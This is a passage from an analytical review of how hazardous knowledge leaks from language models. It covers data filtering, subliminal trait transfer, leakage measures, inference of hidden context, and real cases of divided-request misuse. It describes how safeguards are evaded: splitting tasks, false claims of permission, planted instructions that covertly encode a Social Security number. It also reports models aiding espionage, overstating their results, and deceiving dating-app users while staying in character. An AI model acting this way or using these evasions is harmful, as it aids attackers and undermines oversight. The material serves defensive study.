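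Unlike GPT-3.5, which inferred that City 50337 was Paris, these models did not infer the subject that had been filtered out. One reason is probably the breadth of the filter. In its strictest form, it deleted any document with two listed terms, which removed much of the indirect evidence along with the direct statements. A filter that broad would also have deleted the distances to City 50337. The city task was also easier, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was and only had to connect a code to it. A filtered model may never have been trained on any text about the technical detail it would need to infer. The functions task is closer to inferring new knowledge, and GPT-3.5 did learn formulas as arbitrary as "add 883". But each formula is a single step, and a hazardous procedure may require many steps, all of them correct.

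The evidence so far suggests that larger models are not better at inferring removed knowledge from the data that remains. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models of widely different sizes. The filter worked better on the larger ones. In the medical domain, it set the largest models back as far as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. If larger models were good at filling the gaps by inference, the filter should have worked less well on them. Filtering individual tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering whole documents, and did less damage to other abilities.

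Labelling the documents to be filtered remains difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that when O'Brien's classifier was sensitive enough to catch 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. The paper discusses an alternative, knowledge localisation, in which the developer steers what the model learns about a subject into a chosen set of parameters and then deletes those parameters. Related material tends to end up in the same parameters even when it is unlabelled. The method has worked with only half of the harmful examples labelled, which is too few for filtering to succeed.

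Some developers' filters are less specific than these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal data and content that is "not safe for work" from a new model's training data. It leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

Filtering also works less well on behaviour than on facts. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude without any precise knowledge.

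### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Behaviour can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to that behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. The researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love owls and has it continue sequences of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researcher then fine-tunes a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction to love owls. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

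A patient person could work out from the distances that the city is Paris, but nobody could detect a love of owls by reading the numbers. The signal is in how often the teacher chooses each number. If the instruction raised the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.1%, for example, no single answer would look odd. But across 10,000 answers of ten numbers each, that number would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

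Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for how the student picks up the preference from the numbers. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes while producing an answer, in a particular direction. This shift makes "owl" more likely in answers about animals and, as a side effect, changes which numbers the teacher chooses. A student trained to imitate the numbers learns a similar shift, which also changes what it says about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect on the student almost disappeared.

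A string filter can't remove the signal because the text contains only permitted characters, and a semantic classifier can't because the numbers have no meaning. Deleting selected numbers can work. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and that masking those positions mostly stops it. But a developer who has only the text can't find those positions, because that requires comparing teachers.

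Ordinary prose can also transmit a model's traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that favoured dolphins paraphrased unrelated text. A small model trained on those paraphrases named the dolphin as its favourite animal in 53.1% of answers, compared with 34.0% after training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The gain for owls was small enough to be chance, and the effects for dogs and flies were not significant.

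In another variant, a semantic filter had a better chance of working. The teacher answered everyday instructions, and a language model that knew the hidden preference removed any answer with even a subtle sign of it. The student still picked up the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later researchers found faint traces of it in the remaining answers that people and models could often identify, so the filter had missed some of the meaning.

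Testing the student only for the teacher's trait can also miss the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of their 900 tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's.

A teacher model can pass a hidden trait to a student without writing the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student that trained on its own answers could pick up a hidden trait from another model that only scored them. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this model's scores and those of a judge without the trait.

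### When the effect disappears

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and usually weak or absent otherwise. According to Blank and colleagues, this is because the side effects on the numbers differ between models. A developer can therefore avoid most of the risk by using a teacher from an unrelated model family, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models.

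The system prompt, the text that introduces the model to its role, also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with a standard system prompt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. In a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA addition, of rank 1, has only 8,000. Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning and concluded that LoRA was responsible for transfer. When Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time and the rank-1 student 87% of the time. But with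 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so transfer does not require LoRA.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student model with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise the sequences. If it has fewer adjustable weights, or too many examples to memorise, it does better by learning the simple shift that produced them. A developer therefore can't declare a dataset safe just because one student trained on it without harm, since the same data may affect a student with different training settings.

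Complex traits are harder to transfer. In *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), the basic method clearly transferred a simple preference in only one of four models and failed with a whole statement about AI and humans. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions and removed anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on the rest improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's.

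The student could already count letters, though weakly. To test entirely new knowledge, Dubiński and colleagues used an arbitrary mathematical function with four inputs and four outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned the format of the answers, but its predictions explained 0%. When the student could also learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to other possible tokens, this rose to 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. On this evidence, a filtered model is unlikely to regain detailed hazardous knowledge from an unfiltered teacher's unrelated text, but access to the teacher's probabilities makes some transfer possible.

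Developers use such probabilities. Beam's developer trained a separate safety model from Beam's own pretrained checkpoint and used it as one of two teachers. The training method typically scores the student's text with the teacher's probabilities. The shared starting point could help both wanted and unwanted traits pass from teacher to student, although the technical report doesn't describe any unwanted traits that did.

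Developers can inspect the teacher model before using it, or look for a trait in the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) takes the second approach. It uses an automated search to turn the training data's effect into a readable prompt, then checks whether the prompt names the hidden animal.

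## Measuring what a set of permitted answers reveals

Filtering a subject out of the training data also keeps it from people with a good reason to ask about it. Many developers therefore leave the knowledge in, train the model to refuse harmful questions, and filter its input and output. Researchers usually test these defences by trying to get a forbidden answer out of the model. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much a reader learns from the permitted answers.

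### Forbidden outputs and forbidden conclusions

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two adversaries. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each request has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores 1 if the model's output is in that set and 0 otherwise. The best-known attack of this kind is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. The model is secure if the adversary can't score 1 on any request.

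An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and already has some idea of what the answer might be. The adversary asks the model a limited number of other questions and succeeds to the extent that the replies increase its confidence in the forbidden answer, even if none of the replies is itself forbidden. A reader who collects the tenant's posts about the castle, the gun and the tram is an inferential adversary, although each post would score 0 in a security test.

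Output filters can work well against jailbreaks, because the forbidden text has to appear in the output. But they have nothing to match if the reader draws the conclusion outside the output. The reader can even combine the outputs of several models that are each safe alone, as Jones and colleagues showed in 2024.

### The leakage formula

Let $p_0$ be the reader's confidence in the forbidden answer before the exchange and $p_1$ the confidence afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

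$$L = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Here are some examples with natural logarithms:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.17 |

The first two rows show why the formula multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence. Both readers became nine times as confident, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score. But the second reader still thinks the answer very unlikely and would hardly act on it. Counting correct answers before and after would be simpler, but it would miss changes in confidence that don't change which answer the reader thinks most likely.

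The formula measures how much a reader learned, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the reader has become. A reader whose confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.5 scores almost as much as one whose confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although the first could settle the question just as well by tossing a coin. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 scores only 0.53, yet that step could persuade someone to act.

The measure also ignores any gain in confidence about other answers. A reader who becomes certain of something false has learned nothing forbidden, so Glukhov and colleagues count this as a success for the defence. Duong and colleagues' experiment with swapped pronouns is a reason for caution, because readers who know that a text is reliably wrong can reverse its errors.

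### A test with a guard model

Glukhov and colleagues tried out the measure in an October 2024 preprint, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The reader was a small language model, which could have about six exchanges with a much larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, before it answered. A guard model (a semantic classifier that screens a chatbot's messages) checked the larger model's input and output. The researchers kept only questions that the guard would have flagged if the small model had asked them directly, which left 35 in one subject and 64 in another. The small model asked related questions that looked harmless and inferred an answer from the replies.

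Average leakage was between 0.38 and 0.95, depending on the subject and the small model. A reader who starts out guessing evenly among four options and ends up certain of the right one would score ln 4, or about 1.39. The guard flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 exchanges out of about six, so an operator looking for accounts with repeated flags would have noticed little. An automated jailbreak that used the same small models leaked less (0.16 to 0.43) and in most cases triggered more flags (0.13 to 2.07). The difference in leakage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

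The version that Glukhov and colleagues published in 2025 included a larger test, with 744 questions in three subjects, four large models and more guards. The indirect questions again led to more leakage than the jailbreak. One of the large models had been through unlearning, which is further training meant to erase hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had lowered its score on the full set of questions from 66.0% to 37.5%, but the indirect questions worked about as well on it as on the others. This is weak evidence against unlearning in general, because the researchers lacked the resources to tune the method and the model retained a good deal of knowledge.

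Several limitations make these results an unreliable measure of real danger. Experts had not considered the test questions dangerous knowledge in themselves. The questions were also multiple choice, so the small model only had to pick the right answer, whereas someone with an open question would have to come up with it. The method often failed when the small model asked questions that made no sense out of context, or when the answer was a fact that could not be inferred from others.

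The measured improvement also depends on the starting point. The researchers compared the small model's final answer with its immediate one, so some of the improvement may have come from working through the problem in steps. A small model of 2024 also knew much less than many human readers, who could have found the same replies in a textbook. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) criticizes existing tests on these grounds, since a person could pass most of them with internet searches and an open model without safety training. Its own questions are too hard for weak models. A weak model alone scored close to chance and strong models mostly refused, but the weak model's performance rose by 35% when it could split its requests into parts and send them to a strong model.

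### Limiting leakage by withholding answers

The defence that Glukhov and colleagues propose, which they call information censorship, limits leakage directly. The operator chooses a bound $\varepsilon$ and ensures that no single answer leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever the question and whichever reader asks it, within a specified set of possible readers. For $k$ answers, the total leakage $L_k$ then satisfies

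$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how far answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the true answer to the forbidden question is fixed.

The extra term is necessary because answers can reveal more together than separately. Suppose one answer is a random four-digit number, and another gives the last four digits of the sum of that number and somebody's PIN. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the PIN, so $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but a reader with both can recover the PIN by subtracting. If the answers are independent apart from their connection to the secret, the extra term disappears and the bounds add up.

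One way to meet the bound is to withhold answers at random, a method adapted from surveys like the coin-toss one described earlier. If the most revealing answer could leak $L_{\max}$, the service returns a real answer with probability

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\,1\right)$$

and otherwise returns nothing. With a worst case of 0.5 and a bound of 0.05, $t$ is 0.1. The service therefore answers one question in ten, and honest users get no more answers than anyone else.

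This mechanism makes leaks rarer, but whenever the service answers, the reader still gets the full 0.5. Over ten independent attempts at the same question, the chance of at least one answer is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and the bound grows to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, as much as the unprotected answer leaks. To keep the total at 0.05 over ten attempts, the service would have to answer only one question in a hundred. A service that remembered earlier requests could control the total leak more carefully, but the simple bound is calculated for a service that can't, because a user can open a new session each time.

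In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) calculate that if each reply reveals $I$ bits about a secret, an adversary needs at least $\log_2(1/\delta)/I$ questions to reduce the chance of error to $\delta$. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 660 questions at 0.01 bits per reply and 66 at 0.1 bits. In tests on seven models, adversaries who saw only the answers needed about a thousand questions. Also showing them the model's scores for possible tokens cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. A limit on the number of questions is therefore much less useful for a service that displays its model's reasoning.

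### Why honest users pay

Withholding at random is a crude method, and the published version of the paper moves it to an appendix. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that meets their bound has a cost. They treat an honest user as someone who also wants to learn something, and they measure usefulness as the amount of information the user gains from an answer. This gain can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

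- the leakage bound $\varepsilon$;
- the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who already knew the forbidden answer;
- the amount that the model's answer tells an adversary about permitted conclusions.

The second quantity is large for someone who asks about cooking, because information about how to sabotage a factory is irrelevant to the question. It is close to zero for a safety inspector whose question has the same answer as the saboteur's. Under the theorem, a service can therefore be useful for most purposes and nearly useless for defensive work in the same field as the harm. To apply the restrictions only where they are needed, the operator would need a classifier to recognise the relevant questions, and that classifier would have its own limits.

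The third quantity allows some useful answers even close to a forbidden subject, as long as they lead an adversary towards permitted conclusions. But a model could also do this by giving false answers, which would mislead the inspector as well as the saboteur.

The proof applies only to defences that guarantee the bound. An operator who accepts some risk and relies on classifiers and monitors can keep more of the model's usefulness, but won't know exactly how much information leaks.

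### Estimating what the reader already knows

Every calculation above requires knowing the reader's initial confidence. In the experiment, the researchers could read it from the small model's probabilities, but a company that runs a chatbot doesn't know who is asking. A novice may learn nothing from an answer and an expert may already know it, while someone else may get from it the one fact they were missing.

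Privacy researchers have faced this problem for decades. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal. The main obstacle is what the reader may already know from other sources. In their best-known example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is secret, and a reader knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights by nationality then reveals her height, even if she isn't in the database.

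*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) argues more generally that any release containing substantive information will disclose too much to some reader. Suppose a reader already knows everyone's data except one person's. If that reader learns the group's average height, they can calculate the missing height.

For language models, this means that the set of readers in Glukhov's bound can't include everyone. If it includes a person for whom one harmless answer supplies the last missing piece of information, the worst case becomes very large. With the same bound of 0.05, one possible reader who could go from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the share of answered questions from one in ten to about one in forty. If the operator leaves that reader out, the guarantee doesn't cover the person most able to do harm, so the operator has to decide whom to include by judgment rather than calculation.

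Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, argue that the impossibility result is less damaging than people think. They protect features that vary unpredictably from person to person, but not facts about a whole population, such as average height. They define leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can improve a reader's chance of guessing any feature of the secret. If that factor is at most 10, a reader who had one chance in 10,000 of guessing a random PIN has at most one chance in 1,000 after seeing the answer. The guarantee holds against a large class of readers whatever they believe beforehand, so nobody has to estimate those beliefs.

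Calculating the leakage requires assumptions about how the secrets are distributed. In the coin-toss survey, if half of the population would truthfully say yes, the leakage of a yes reply is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If only 1% would, the leakage is 1.08, close to the differential privacy bound of ln 3, or 1.10.

This approach suits private facts better than hazardous ones. PINs and illnesses differ between people, so it makes sense to ask how they are distributed. A fact of chemistry is the same for everyone, so the only uncertainty about it is in the reader's mind, which brings back the original problem.

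The proposed defence also needs a list of forbidden questions. These can be broader than the entries in a word list, because one question covers every way of stating its answer, but someone still has to think of them. The defence also assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. That is true if the service withholds all answers equally often. If it withholds only those close to a forbidden subject, an empty reply reveals that the answer is close to one.

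### Secrets that affect unrelated answers

In the examples so far, a careful reader could identify the answer that gave the secret away. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, study leaks in which no sentence contains a clue. An assistant often has private material in its context, such as a calendar, health records or a password. Huang and colleagues found that assistants hint at this material in messages they write for users. Fairoze and colleagues asked whether a secret also changes the wording, length or choice of numbers in unrelated answers.

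The problem can be described as a game. A challenger gives a model a private context, and an observer tries to find out whether some statement about that context is true, for example that it mentions a pregnancy. The observer sends the model a fixed number of permitted requests, reads the replies and guesses yes or no. It sees only the text of the replies, as any customer would.

Before the game, the observer tests the same public model on contexts it wrote itself, so it knows the right answer for each. It measures how often the model gives each kind of reply when the statement is true and when it is false. During the game, the observer considers both assumptions, multiplies the probabilities of the replies it receives under each, and chooses the assumption with the larger product. Suppose 60% of replies are long when the statement is true and 50% when it is false. One long reply is weak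 evidence, but if 60 of 100 independent replies are long, the evidence favours "true" by about 7.5 to 1.

The main experiment used numbers instead of yes-or-no statements. In April 2026, the researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained small language models to guess the number from replies to harmless requests.

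For two-digit numbers, the best of these decoders recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four digits, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 attempts, it recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For eight digits, it got 41% of the individual digits right with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less, and nothing measurable at four digits or more.

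The researchers drew the two-digit numbers at random, so an observer starts by giving each possible number a probability of 0.01. An observer who becomes certain of the number gains ln 100, or about 4.6, on Glukhov's measure.

These are best-case figures for the observer, who could choose the requests and decoder that worked best. Recovering the two-digit numbers was also easier than it sounds, because all the numbers in the test had appeared in the decoder's training data. Only five of the 98 different four-digit numbers had appeared there. The observer also had to know how long the number was, and most of the leakage came from requests for lists of numbers, which few people send to an assistant.

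A further test used 178 real requests from chatbot users, a one-digit secret and six of the models. The researchers deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them, which is about as strict as a string filter for numbers can be. A decoder that compared the general content of the replies still identified the secret digit 61.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, where chance is 10%. For GPT-5.4, a decoder based on the length of the replies was right 41.3% of the time. Both decoders relied on features that no list of forbidden strings could cover. The test had only 80 cases for each model.

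### Avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues think that much of the leakage comes from the attempt to keep the secret. A model that has to protect the number 47 tends to avoid it in replies where it would otherwise turn up by chance, and an observer can notice that it is missing. The researchers call this suppression and measure it as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}},$$

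where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length in the model's replies and $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is how often it would appear by chance. A two-digit number has a chance rate of 1%. If the model produces it only 0.2% of the time, suppression is 0.8.

Models that suppressed the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leaked and those that didn't, so it is weak evidence about the order among those that leaked. Contexts that held several numbers provide better evidence. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance in four of six models, but recovered the other numbers in the same context no more often than chance.

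The wording of the instruction also mattered. With a brief request to keep the number private, the decoder identified 5.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits, which is below chance. With a long, emphatic confidentiality policy, it identified 64.3%. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily regardless of the wording. An operator who responds to a leak with a sterner instruction may therefore make the leak worse. A string filter that deleted the secret number from every reply could have the same effect, because the number would never appear.

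Fairoze and colleagues also conclude that more capable models leak more, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one open model, leakage increased during training. But of two small, cheap models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaked a lot and GPT-5.4 nano leaked very little. Across all eight models, the relationship between leakage and a public ranking of model quality is no longer statistically significant if either of two models is left out.

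### Yes-or-no facts about a user

The researchers ran the original game with the kind of memories an assistant stores about its user. They took 15 facts about one fictional person, gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of them, and had it do routine tasks such as writing an email. For each fact, a trained classifier predicted from the text whether the fact had been in the model's context.

The classifier detected 63.8% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. The difference between these rates, 0.319, is its advantage over guessing. For comparison, the researchers used another language model to look for facts that the text openly repeated. That model detected 8.2% of the facts that were present, with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier detected 14.0%.

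In one email explaining a change in the user's productivity at work, the model mentioned four days of leave for a court case. Both methods detected that memory. The context also included a memory that the user had read two books about adoption. The email didn't refer to the books, but the classifier still detected that memory.

A signal this weak would not identify many people. If one user in a hundred had a particular fact in memory, only about 2% of the classifier's positive results would be correct at its normal setting, and just under 6% at its cautious setting. The test also covered only one user and one model, and the classifier learned from that same user's memories, so it might do worse on a stranger. However, an observer could collect many messages from the same assistant and combine the evidence.

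Preparing such an attack costs more for longer secrets. Learning to read two-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134 in fees, and the more elaborate method for four-digit numbers cost about $5,000. The observer pays this only once per model and can then use the decoder on every customer's assistant.

In a final experiment, the researchers planted hidden instructions that made an assistant encode its user's nine-digit US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its text. They recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote the number in plain digits in 69 of its trials, so an ordinary pattern filter could have caught nearly all of them. The same filter would have found nothing in Gemini's trials, because Gemini never wrote the number in plain digits.

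### Untested remedies

Fairoze and colleagues propose, but did not test, training the model until its replies are the same, on average, whatever the protected value is. For short numbers, this would mean producing the secret exactly as often as any other number. A string filter would sometimes detect the secret in the output, but an observer could not tell it from the other numbers. They don't know how to do the same for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the alternatives that the model would have to treat equally.

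A simpler precaution is to keep the secret out of the context, since a model's replies can't depend on something it never received. This could work for a password, which a separate program can enter on the assistant's behalf. It is less practical for a medical condition that the assistant must consider when it books a hotel or plans a meal.

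## Divided requests in reported misuse

A divided request is a harmful task split into several requests to a model, each of which looks harmless alone (researchers call it a decomposition attack). In an experiment, Glukhov and colleagues set up a small model to divide a forbidden question this way. AI companies and security investigators have reported that people also do this outside laboratories, for espionage, weapons development, illicit trade and fraud. The same reports describe a lot of undisguised misuse, and none of them shows how common either kind is.

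### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company links to the Chinese state was using the agent to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Its software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

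A reviewer who saw only one of these tasks would have taken it for routine security testing of the kind that companies pay for. The operators also claimed to work for security firms, so Claude had a false explanation for the tasks as well as an incomplete view of them. Anthropic's account doesn't show how much of the group's success came from the lie and how much from dividing the work.

The pattern of activity was much more revealing. The group targeted many organisations at once and, at its busiest, made thousands of requests, often several per second. (A shorter announcement from Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected a day later.) Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the group had launched its attacks. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations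 and the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery, so the group had to check its results. The group mostly used existing open-source tools, which suggests that Claude contributed speed and labour more than new techniques.

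### Harm that shows up across a whole account

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the four cases below, a reviewer would have learned little from a typical request.

| Case | A typical request | What the wider record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Buying goods for Russian defence customers | A price enquiry, a tender document or a search for suppliers | A plan to route goods through other countries and hide who would use them |
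| A weapons group in Yemen | Work on one part of a control program | Three weapons programmes |
| Spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran | An ordinary web-development task | Parts of the same toolkit, spread over 16 small organisations' free accounts |
| A network of more than 20 dating apps | A chat with a companion character | More than 4,700 AI personas on apps that advertised only human members |

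Anthropic says the Russian purchases were particularly hard to identify because each request seemed mundane. However, the buyer also used Claude to write briefings for a director, which openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that checks each message separately could have detected the purpose from one of those briefings alone.

The Yemeni group split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into weapons work and banned its accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that it could run without Claude.

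The Iranian toolkit offers the most direct comparison between open and divided requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, and Anthropic reports that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the difference is unknown. In another case, two units linked to Iran's security agencies asked for help with surveillance. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it often helped write the software the units used for profiling.

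The dating apps don't quite fit the definition of a divided request. Each message was deceptive in itself, but what made it deceptive was the apps' promise of human company, which was made outside the chat. In two weeks, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic says that nobody could see the deception from inside an exchange. That seems a little generous, since the operator's instructions told Claude never to disclose that it was automated. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

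Other users in the report hid very little. One user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. The problem was clear from that answer alone, so a record of earlier messages would have added little.

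### Evidence from outside the chat

Anthropic attributes most of its discoveries to "internal investigations" or "internal detections" and says little more, but it sometimes credits outsiders. A project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped it off about an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI shared a tip that led to an account producing batches of political posts in Kenya. In a network of about 70 fake news sites, rewriting each article could have passed for ordinary editing, but the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

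A blocked message can also lead investigators to its context. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a biology grant application. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the application placed the work at a military institute. This mismatch prompted a wider investigation, which found a platform reselling access to dozens of scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

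OpenAI relied on outside evidence to make sense of a job-application fraud. Its *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write résumés, cover letters and answers to interview questions, which millions of honest applicants could also request. The accounts also invented people to give the applicants references, and wrote advertisements for helpers who would keep company laptops in their homes. Microsoft and Google had already described this pattern in schemes that may be connected to North Korea. After getting a job, the users had ChatGPT do some of the work and invent excuses for avoiding video calls. A request for such an excuse is unusual, but many honest employees who are shy might also make it.

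OpenAI banned dozens of accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities. It had found more such accounts by June. That month, a second report with the same title, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), described operators who automated résumés and contractors who filled in applications. OpenAI could not determine where any of these people were or whether the schemes had succeeded. It mentioned no refusals in the report, but said that using ChatGPT at every step had exposed the whole process to its investigators.

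Translating a text or fixing some code may be innocent or not, depending on the context. OpenAI calls such requests a grey zone, and explained in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour. In one group of Korean-language accounts, each account kept to one kind of programming task, so even a complete record of one account would have shown only part of the work. OpenAI connected the group to a known hacking campaign through similarities with a security company's report. In another group, someone had registered an account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

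OpenAI says that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests in these hacking cases, and that it found no evidence that they had given anyone new offensive capabilities. That is reassuring about the models of 2025, but someone who can already write malicious code still benefits from writing it faster. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed a month later showed how much routine work a model could take over.

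### Logs that attackers left behind

AI companies report on their own customers, using their own data. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, instead collected prompt logs that attackers' programs had saved while using several companies' models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake.

Talos found that attackers had successfully divided risky work across sessions and files, but they often didn't need to, because an unverified claim of permission was enough. The clearest example of division was Hephaestus, a toolkit that distributed a hacking campaign among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign of refusals. These findings closely resemble what Anthropic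 had reported the year before, and Talos has no AI model of its own to defend.

Models sometimes objected too late. One user asked for a tool to test how well his home network could withstand a flood of traffic. His later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model objected more and more strongly, but it had already written the basic tool. The model could see the earlier messages, so the problem in this case was that the revealing ones came last.

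In another log, the missing evidence was outside the conversation. A user wanted to email tens of millions of addresses about a social site called Tubely. The assistant first described the plan as close to phishing, then dropped its objection when he said the recipients were former members. Talos looked up the site and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that it had taken contacts from members' address books and sent them invitations. A stateful monitor could have detected that the user's files listed other companies as the source of the addresses, but finding the old complaints required a web search.

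Many of the attackers got poor results. One of them tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once, and the Tubely user's emails failed an authentication check day after day. Talos concludes that novices could build malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers gained a great deal.

Talos could not always tell who was an attacker. One workspace, which contained more than 40 reports of security flaws and a list of systems the user had permission to test, appeared to belong to an honest researcher. Other logs were ambiguous. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection from the models, but that this is difficult because they also have to be useful to people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

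### How common divided requests are

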